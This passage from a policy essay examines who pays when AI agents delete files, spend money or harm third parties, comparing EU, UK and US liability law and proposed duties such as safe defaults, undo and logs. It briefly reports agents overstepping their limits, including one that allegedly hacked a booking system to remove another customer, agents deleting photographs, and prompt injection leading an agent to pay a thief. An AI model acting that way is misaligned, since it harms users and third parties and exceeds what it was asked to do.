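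Add-on authors are unlikely to pay because they may be anonymous, have no money or live in another country. OpenAI tells people not to enable an app in ChatGPT unless they "know and trust" the application behind it and have read its terms, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once the app has sent it to another company. The maker of the operating system is also unlikely to pay, because Windows or macOS worked as designed when it deleted the files at the command of a program running under the owner's account.

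### When the law overrides the terms

These limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs both companies' terms for American users, doesn't let a company contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. Courts there also generally won't enforce a waiver for gross negligence, but an ordinary software fault doesn't fall under any of these exceptions.

European consumers have more protection. Under EU law, an unfair term in a standard consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets people claim repair or payment if digital content supplied under a contract damages their device or other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented the damage. It isn't clear how a court would apply this to an agent that misunderstood a request.

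OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, which gives European customers a company they can sue inside the EU.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A bigger change takes effect on 9 December 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853), the maker of a defective product owes compensation for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. The definition of a product now includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the user's computer or in the cloud. The directive covers free products as well as paid ones if a business supplies them.

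Makers must also pay for destroyed data if the owner doesn't use it for work. They cannot exclude or cap this liability in their terms, so a free user has the same rights as someone who pays $200 a month. Under the old rules, victims bore the first €500 of property damage. The new rules remove that deduction (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which makes small claims more worthwhile.

The parent would still have to prove that the agent was defective, that the files are gone and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users, so they may expect more protection from a desktop app for everyone than from a command-line tool for programmers. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts also have to allow for foreseeable misuse,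 including lapses of concentration. This could help someone who approved a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones.

Three rules make the proof easier:

- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned during normal use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes photographs when asked to rename them looks similar, but if the user asked it to "clean up" the folder, the company could argue that it did as it was told.
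- **Disclosure.** Once the parent has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Technical complexity.** If a defect or its link to the damage is too hard to prove, the parent need only show that it is likely. People suing over an AI system don't have to explain how it works.

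The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for accidental deletions or prompt injection, because both are well known. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law doesn't allow this defence.

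The company's liability stays the same if an attacker exploits a security hole, but a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user is partly to blame. The directive's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update. That could count against novices who leave old versions running, and experts who switched to full access mode would face a similar argument. A company might also argue that people without backups are partly to blame for their losses, a question the directive doesn't settle.

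### How much a European claimant could recover

Even if the parent wins, the compensation may be small. The directive covers material losses, including the cost of recovering data, so the $700 bill should qualify. National law determines whether the parent gets anything for the unrecoverable photographs. Freeman and colleagues write that Germany's draft law allows claims for non-material harm under general civil-law principles. Those principles mostly limit such payments to injuries to a person's body, health or freedom, so lost photographs probably wouldn't qualify. Someone who can't afford the recovery firm may also find it harder to prove a material loss, because they have no bill to show the court.

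The directive has four other gaps that matter for local agents:

- **Work data.** Files that the owner uses for work don't qualify, even if the owner also uses them privately. A self-employed person who keeps family photographs and customer records on one laptop could claim only for the photographs.
- **Leaks and spending.** The directive doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help if an agent sent a private letter to a stranger or bought the wrong flight. Data protection law may provide a claim for a leak.
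- **Free software.** The directive excludes open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This probably excludes OpenClaw itself if its foundation earns nothing from supplying it, and it should exclude most add-ons by hobbyists.
- **Older products.** The new rules apply only to products that first went on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* has the original date, 9 December, but the EU has since corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

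Despite the exclusion for free software, some OpenClaw owners may have a claim against somebody else. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A person who substantially modifies the agent and then sells it can count as its manufacturer, which might apply to some of the paid installers in China's OpenClaw boom if they worked in Europe. The owner could also pursue the company that supplied the model, since the model is a separate product. That company would probably reply that its model only produces text, and that OpenClaw ran the command without a sandbox or a permission prompt. OpenClaw owners therefore have the weakest claim, even though their agent has the fewest default protections.

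Volunteers first released OpenClaw, and OpenAI first released ChatGPT Work, well before the cut-off date. An update can still bring an older product under the new rules if it changes the product substantially, for example by adding a new purpose and a danger that the maker had not foreseen. Agents change so often that lawyers will probably argue for years about which updates qualify. A user with automatic updates may never know which version deleted the files or when it came out.

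A claim also depends on where the parent lives, because an EU directive takes effect through national laws. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had passed their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament adopted its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects it to apply from 9 December. At least four of the 27 member states have therefore passed laws. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

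### Why a claim is hard in the United States

An American parent could sue under contract, negligence or product liability law, but each route has a serious obstacle. The contract contains the exclusions and caps described above. Some states restrict "as is" sales to consumers, but lawmakers generally wrote those rules for physical goods.

To prove negligence, the parent has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable even if they were careful) if they see AI as socially useful. People would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is little agreement yet on what counts as careful. US courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses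 unless somebody was hurt or other property was damaged, and they disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

Product liability law has the same problem with lost data. Courts have also traditionally applied it to physical objects, but some judges have let product liability claims over apps proceed, so software isn't necessarily excluded.

Another law professor, Anat Lior, is more optimistic about proof. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining its software. A court might reason the same way about an agent that deleted a folder it had only been asked to sort. The inference would be weaker if the user's request was vague, or if the model, harness and add-on came from three suppliers who blamed one another.

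*Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979) gives American users some hope of recovering damages despite a contract's liability limit. A family took 32 reels of home movies to a shop to be spliced together, and the processing company threw them away. The receipt limited the shop's liability to the price of new film, but Washington's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit and upheld an award of $7,500. It allowed damages for the films' value to the family, though not for unusual sentimental value. The ruling may not extend to local agents, because the family had handed its films over to a business, while a local agent works on files that stay in the owner's possession.

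No American seems to have brought a reported case in 2026 over files that their own local agent deleted. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits, according to Axios, but these allege that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. The lack of cases over deleted files may reflect the small sums that most users could recover rather than an absence of losses.

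### When the victim is somebody else

Many current disputes about agents concern people or companies other than the user. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

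The customer who lost the place never accepted the agent maker's terms, so the liability caps and exclusions in those terms generally don't apply to them. This can put the customer in a better legal position than the user who paid for the agent. The user may also have to pay part of the customer's claim. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's costs, including legal fees, if their use of its services leads to a claim. OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses.

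The same problem can arise within a family. Nick Davidov's agent deleted his wife's photographs. If someone in her position sued Anthropic, the company could in principle ask her husband to cover the cost. Few couples would want to take that risk, even though a court might not enforce the demand.

### When an agent spends money

Banks have duties when money leaves an account without permission, but they have no reason to pay for deleted photographs. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days usually bears no more than $50 of the thefts. After that, the limit rises to $500. If a customer doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving a statement that shows it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

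A customer who gives an agent a password keeps some of this protection but can lose the part that would cover the agent's mistakes. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than the customer allowed, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators wrote this rule about people, and it isn't settled whether it also covers software, but banks have an obvious reason to apply it to agents.

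| What happens | Who probably pays under US debit rules |
|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong flight | The user, unless the airline gives a refund |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled |
| An add-on steals the password and a thief uses it | The bank, above the customer's share |

The middle case is the hardest. The user gave access to the agent but not to the thief, and transfers by someone who gets access through fraud normally count as unauthorized. But the bank could argue that the agent had permission to use the account and that the agent itself sent the payment.

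Credit cards are safer than debit cards for most users. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and customers can dispute some charges for goods that never arrived or weren't what they ordered. A mistake on a debit card takes money straight from the user's bank account, perhaps just before the rent is due. People with low incomes are less likely to have a credit card, so they may have to give the agent a debit card.

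In the EU, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund unauthorized payments promptly, but not if the customer was grossly negligent with their passwords. Whether sharing a password with an agent is grossly negligent remains unsettled, and the answer may differ between an owner who pastes a banking password into OpenClaw and one who uses a payment service designed for agents.

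OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for transactions that an agent makes for them, and require them to monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. The terms don't take away users' legal rights against the bank, but they make it difficult for a user whose bank refuses to pay to get the money from OpenAI.

Insurance rarely covers these losses. A typical home policy covers belongings against dangers such as fire and theft, but not against an agent's mistake. Some insurers sell cyber insurance to households, but it may pay only after an attack, and people with little money to spare are less likely to have bought it.

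### Who can use these rights?

Most people won't hire a lawyer over $700. Suppose the parent goes to a small claims court without one, has a 40% chance of winning, pays a $75 filing fee and spends 15 hours on the case. If the court can award the full $700, the parent gains $205 on average (0.4 × $700 − $75), or about $14 an hour. If the court enforces a $100 cap, the parent loses $35 on average, so the cap makes the claim not worth bringing.

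The contracts also determine where users can bring disputes. OpenAI requires American users to take most disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Before arbitration, they must spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally. Arbitration isn't always worse for the user, since hearings take place by video if possible and OpenAI won't claim its legal costs unless the case is frivolous. Users can also still go to small claims court. Anthropic's terms have no arbitration clause, but they send all disputes to courts in San Francisco, which is inconvenient for a parent in Ohio with a $700 bill.

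OpenAI's ban on class actions probably matters more. If a faulty update cost 10,000 people $700 each, the total would be $7 million, enough to interest a law firm, but few of those people would bring a case alone. Under OpenAI's terms, if the same lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, the arbitrator handles them in groups of up to 50 with one set of fees. Somebody still has to find and sign up the victims, and people who don't follow technology news may never learn that others had the same problem.

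European consumer organisations can bring some cases on behalf of many people, and the new directive leaves those procedures in place. Under the directive, consumer authorities should also tell people about their rights. This could help novices a good deal if the authorities learn about the failures.

Missing records are a problem in every jurisdiction. Many harnesses keep their logs in the user's home directory, so an agent that deletes that directory can also delete the evidence that it did so. EU courts can order companies to disclose what they hold, but a company may have no copy of a log that existed only on the user's laptop. Experts are more likely to copy the logs at once and write down the version number. A novice may restart the computer, reinstall the agent or ask it to fix the problem, and any of these could overwrite both the records and the deleted photographs. Someone whose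 experienced friend tells them to switch the laptop off and leave it alone may recover more of the photographs and have a better claim.

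## Legal duties that would move losses to makers

Someone who loses $700 to an agent today has to find a company to blame, preserve the evidence and decide whether a claim is worth 15 hours of work. Lawmakers could require makers to prevent more of these losses, or to pay for them without a lawsuit. The main economic argument for either requirement depends on who can prevent a loss most cheaply, and that isn't always the maker.

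### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. One way is to place each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That person or company then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the loss, even if nobody can prove they did something wrong.

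For a default setting, the cheapest preventer is usually the maker, who can change it once for everybody. Suppose a setting gives each of a million users a 2% chance a year of losing files worth $300, so that the expected loss is $6 per user. Suppose also that everyone's time is worth $15 an hour. All these figures are invented:

| Who changes the setting | What it takes | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
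| The maker | $500,000 in total | $0.50 |
| An expert user | 5 minutes | $1.25 |
| A novice user | 2 hours of reading and trial and error | $30.00 |

The expert gains by changing the setting, but the novice would spend $30 to avoid an expected loss of $6 a year, so even if everybody acts sensibly, experts protect themselves and novices go on losing files. The maker could prevent all $6 million of yearly losses for $500,000, but has little reason to do so while users bear them.

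A safer default can also take up users' time. If this one takes each user an extra 10 minutes a year, valued at $2.50, it is still worthwhile. At 30 minutes, valued at $7.50, it costs more than the losses it prevents.

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) looks at the same problem from the user's side. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who reject security advice are behaving rationally, because following it takes more effort than it saves. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. Even advice that always prevents the attack is then worth following only if it takes each user less than about one second a day.

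Permission prompts can easily fail this test. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. At that rate, answering 20 prompts a day would take about 16 hours a year. If a user has a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure, and reading the prompts always prevents it, the effort is worthwhile only if the user would otherwise lose more than 800 hours to a failure.

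Herley's argument is less convincing for rare, severe losses. Many people would give up a lot of time to keep 15 years of family photographs, and someone without savings may reasonably pay more than $6 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $300.

Makers also aren't always the ones who can prevent a loss most easily. For example, only the user knows that a folder holds the only copy of a thesis. When several companies supply the parts of an agent, it can be hard to tell which of them should pay. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, describes the developers of the most advanced models as "best positioned to prevent harm", because they control the training data, test results and safeguards. That control is a good reason to hold these developers responsible when a model misreads a request, but they can't add a sandbox to OpenClaw.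 Anat Lior, the law professor, told Axios that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share of the liability too.

### Six possible duties

| Duty | Who has to act | Who bears a loss that still happens | What a novice must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | The maker, before release | The user | Nothing |
| Undo and logs | The maker, before release | The user, if undo can't restore it | Notice the loss and restore the files |
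| Marketplace duties | The marketplace | The user, unless the law adds compensation | Nothing, if it blocks or disables bad add-ons |
| Negligence | The user, by making a claim | The maker, if it was careless | Prove the carelessness, the cause and the loss |
| Strict liability | The user, by making a claim | The maker | Prove the cause and the loss |
| Compulsory reimbursement | The company, once the user reports a loss | The company, up to any cap | Report the loss and answer questions |

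Design rules require the least from novices, but they provide no compensation when they fail. Under compensation rules, users can recover money only if they know about the rules and apply. Novices would probably do best with a mix of both.

### Laws that already require safer defaults

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and routers. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common combinations of username and password. Makers must give each device its own password or have the owner choose one. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can buy a camera and check.

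The ban doesn't cover local agents because it excludes ordinary laptops and desktop computers. It also sets no minimum strength for passwords that owners choose, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenClaw's control panel from accepting the single letter "a" as a password.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers software as well as hardware, so it should apply to commercial agents that run on people's computers. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report security holes that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then sell products with secure default settings and turn on automatic security updates where suitable, although users can opt out. Where technically feasible, they must also release security fixes separately from new features, which would spare OpenClaw owners from reading release notes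 to work out what to install. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Products on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially modify them later. The act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. OpenClaw's foundation may fall into this group.

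It is less clear whether the act covers an agent that deletes the wrong folder when no attacker is involved. Makers must protect data against changes the user hasn't authorised, and a lawyer could argue that this includes changes an agent makes beyond its instructions. But the act is a cybersecurity law, and an agent running under the user's account technically has the user's permission. The act also doesn't compensate anybody directly, though a breach could support a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

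### Undo, logs and marketplaces

A duty to provide an undo function would apply however a file disappeared, which would avoid the argument over what counts as a security problem. No EU or UK law seems to require such a function. The Cyber Resilience Act does require products to record relevant activity, including changes to data, unless the user opts out.

A law could require that files an agent deletes or overwrites be kept for 30 days where the agent can't reach them, along with a readable log of what it did. Regulators could test this by having an agent delete a folder and asking ordinary users to get it back. Testing the result would be better than prescribing a technique, which might soon be out of date. The log would also help people claim compensation.

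The marketplace can often prevent harm from add-ons most easily, because it can remove a malicious add-on for everyone at once. The law could require it to verify developers' identities and disable installed copies of dangerous add-ons within a set time. The trade association UK Finance wants similar duties for websites where payment fraud begins, including compulsory checks on sellers. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), 58% of the fraud cases UK Finance recorded in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms. A marketplace duty would not protect people who install add-ons from elsewhere.

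### Negligence and strict liability

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when preventing a loss costs more than the loss itself. Suppose the fix in the invented example cost the maker $8 million a year instead of $500,000. Under either rule, a careful company would leave the setting alone, because the fix would prevent only $6 million in losses. Users would bear those losses under a negligence rule, since the company was not careless, but the company would pay for them under strict liability.

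When prevention is cheap, negligence and strict liability should lead to the same fix, provided that courts can recognise reasonable care. Courts may be unable to do this for agents, because few accepted standards exist. If a court didn't think reasonable care required a recovery folder, a company could leave it out and still win. Strict liability avoids this problem by leaving the company to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

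Few people will bring a claim over a few hundred dollars under either rule, so companies can expect to pay much less than the full $6 million and have less reason to prevent the losses.

### Would US bills protect an agent's own user?

Most of the liability proposals in Congress concern harm to people other than the user. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent's own user presumably isn't a third party. Under such a law, Nick Davidov's wife might have a claim over her deleted photographs, but he would have no claim if the photographs had been his. The other two major bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, focus on testing advanced models and blocking dangerous ones.

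Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a duty to design against catastrophic risks, which would not include the loss of a folder. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so consumers could lose protection if their state adopted stronger rules.

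Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in the Senate to go further and hold both makers and users civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses an advanced model. Depending on what counted as misuse, a novice whose agent hacked a booking system could become a defendant.

The AI LEAD Act of 2025 comes closest to protecting users. It would treat AI systems as products, and its sponsor Josh Hawley said it would let "any consumer" sue over harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Under the version on congress.wiki, someone claiming a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the risk. This might be fairly easy for deleted files, because sandboxes and recovery folders already exist, but the user would still have to bring the case.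 Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### The UK's refund rule for payment fraud

Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster from one UK account to another. In 2023, firms in the earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of such losses, and most other firms refunded far less.

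The victim reports the fraud to their own bank, which must normally refund them within five business days. The bank that gave the fraudster an account then pays half the cost, so both banks have a reason to prevent fraud. The duty covers up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator first planned a cap of £415,000, according to Ramsey in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a clear warning, and it can withhold the first £100. Neither exception applies to vulnerable customers if their circumstances materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. A recent bereavement could therefore count, even for someone who normally manages money well.

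This protection depends heavily on the bank. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share of claims in which a firm identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38% across firms. The firms' customers may differ, but probably not by that much. An agent with safe defaults protects vulnerable people without anyone having to identify them.

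#### What happened to fraud

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims between October 2024 and March 2026, and that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. The 88% leaves out losses the rule doesn't cover, such as payments abroad. Frontier Economics, which counted a wider range of payment fraud, found that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%.

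Fraud losses also fell in the first year, to about 21% (£73 million a year) below their 2023 level. Firms' total refunds stayed about the same because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs, such as fraud checks and claims handling, rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms receiving the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the idea that liability changed firms' behaviour, although unusually high rates often fall somewhat on their own.

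Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and fraud that victims hadn't yet reported fell at the same rate as reported fraud, the yearly result would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million.

However, Business Quarter reports that this type of fraud rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and that the number of cases rose by 25%. These figures come from UK Finance, which includes international payments and counts cases when firms close them, so some of the fraud happened before 2026. But purchase scams made up 69% of the cases, and buyers usually discover within weeks that something hasn't arrived, so some of the increase is probably new fraud. UK Finance argues that refunds are "not stopping fraud"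 and that technology and telecoms companies should do more.

#### Could agents have a similar rule?

The UK rule doesn't cover most agent failures. It doesn't apply when an agent books the wrong flight, because the money went to a real airline, or when an agent deletes a folder, because that involves no payment. If a hidden instruction tricks the agent but not its owner, it is unclear whether the owner counts as a victim of deception. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for payments by agents that will cover delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

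A similar rule for agents could require the company selling the harness to refund mistaken payments and reasonable data recovery bills within a few days, up to a cap. The company could then recover part of the cost from the model's supplier or an add-on marketplace, much as UK banks share the cost of refunds. Lost photographs are harder to compensate for, because the company can't easily check what they were worth or whether they existed. A fixed payment and a tamper-proof log would reduce disputes, but the payment would sometimes be too low.

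Novices would also have to know about the rule. In January 2025 only 24% of UK consumers knew that banks had to refund victims, and only half of victims asked for their money back. A harness could offer a claim form whenever a user reports lost files.

### The case against makers' liability

People who try experimental tools often know that the tools break, and adults arguably have the right to risk their own laptops. This is a good defence of OpenClaw as a hobby project, but a much weaker one for a mass-market product such as ChatGPT Work. Accepting a risk requires understanding it, and a third of Americans lack basic digital skills, according to *Digital Gaps, Cyber Threats* (Edwards, 2025). Edwards also warns against dividing people into the vulnerable and everyone else, citing a financial advice columnist who handed scammers $50,000 in a shoe box.

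Liability is harder to impose on volunteer developers, who give their software away. They can't insure thousands of strangers against losing their files, and might stop publishing if the law required it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The European exemptions for non-commercial software avoid this, but leave its users with nobody to claim from. A compromise would be to require compensation from anyone who sells, hosts or installs an agent for money, and only safe defaults from volunteers. Changing a default often takes little work even for a small project, though maintaining a sandbox on several operating systems takes a lot.

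Liability can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a bad month over more customers. Kahn adds that liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that pays for every failure will want to control the whole product. In the UK, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most of the payment firms in Frontier Economics' sample, but rose by 2.6% at one firm. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, but it covered only the first year.

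People may also take more risks if somebody else pays for their mistakes. In its *Draft cost benefit analysis* (2024), the Payment Systems Regulator gave this as one reason for lowering its planned cap. The evidence so far is reassuring but weak. Firms rejected few claims for lack of care, and proven false claims made up only 0.5% of claims by value. In a survey described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, victims who had received refunds said they felt more vigilant. But firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness was hard to prove. Three quarters of consumers also didn't know about the rule, so they couldn't have relied on it.

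An excess, the part of each loss that the victim bears, gives people a reason to stay careful, but a fixed excess takes a larger share of small losses. The most common payment scams in that survey cost victims less than £200. With a £100 excess, someone who lost £150 gets back only a third of it. The excess on losses caused by agents could instead be a percentage of the loss, with no excess for people on low incomes.

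Companies will probably pass some of their costs on to customers. In the UK, the extra £44 million to £56 million comes to about £1 a year per adult. In the invented example, charging every user $6 a year would cover all the losses, even if nothing were fixed. This works like insurance, and someone who can't afford to lose $300 may well prefer to pay 50 cents a month. People on free plans could still lose out if companies withdrew those plans. Equal prices would also make poorer users pay towards richer users' larger losses, unless the law capped each claim fairly low. The UK's £85,000 cap is too high to prevent this, since more than 99% of eligible claims are smaller.

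### Expert mode and how people get talked into it

Strict rules might spoil agents for experts, but makers could plausibly avoid this by offering protected defaults for everyone and a separate expert mode with fewer limits. The maker would remain fully responsible for failures in the ordinary mode, while a user who deliberately chose expert mode would accept some of the extra risk.

This gives makers a reason to move people into expert mode. A company could reduce its liability by making the ordinary mode tedious, or by offering the switch whenever a command fails, as OpenClaw's error message did with a security check. A malicious add-on's author could also instruct novices to turn the mode on, and a hurried installer might do it without telling the customer.

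The UK refund rule is useful here because it is based on the fact that criminals can talk people into authorising almost anything. A customer who was tricked can get the money back even after typing in the account number and pressing "send". Similarly, the maker should remain responsible if an attacker or a misleading prompt led the user to click "enable expert mode".

Makers could reduce the chance of that by keeping the switch out of error messages and permission prompts, delaying its effect by a day, and limiting expert mode to one folder for a week. The delay would help people whom someone else is rushing, and experts could plan around it. Undo and logs should stay on in both modes, because experts also delete folders by mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with agents, so regulators would need to see how many people switch and why. People ran Claude Code without permission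 prompts in a quarter of interactive sessions. If expert mode in a consumer agent became that common, many of its users would probably be novices.
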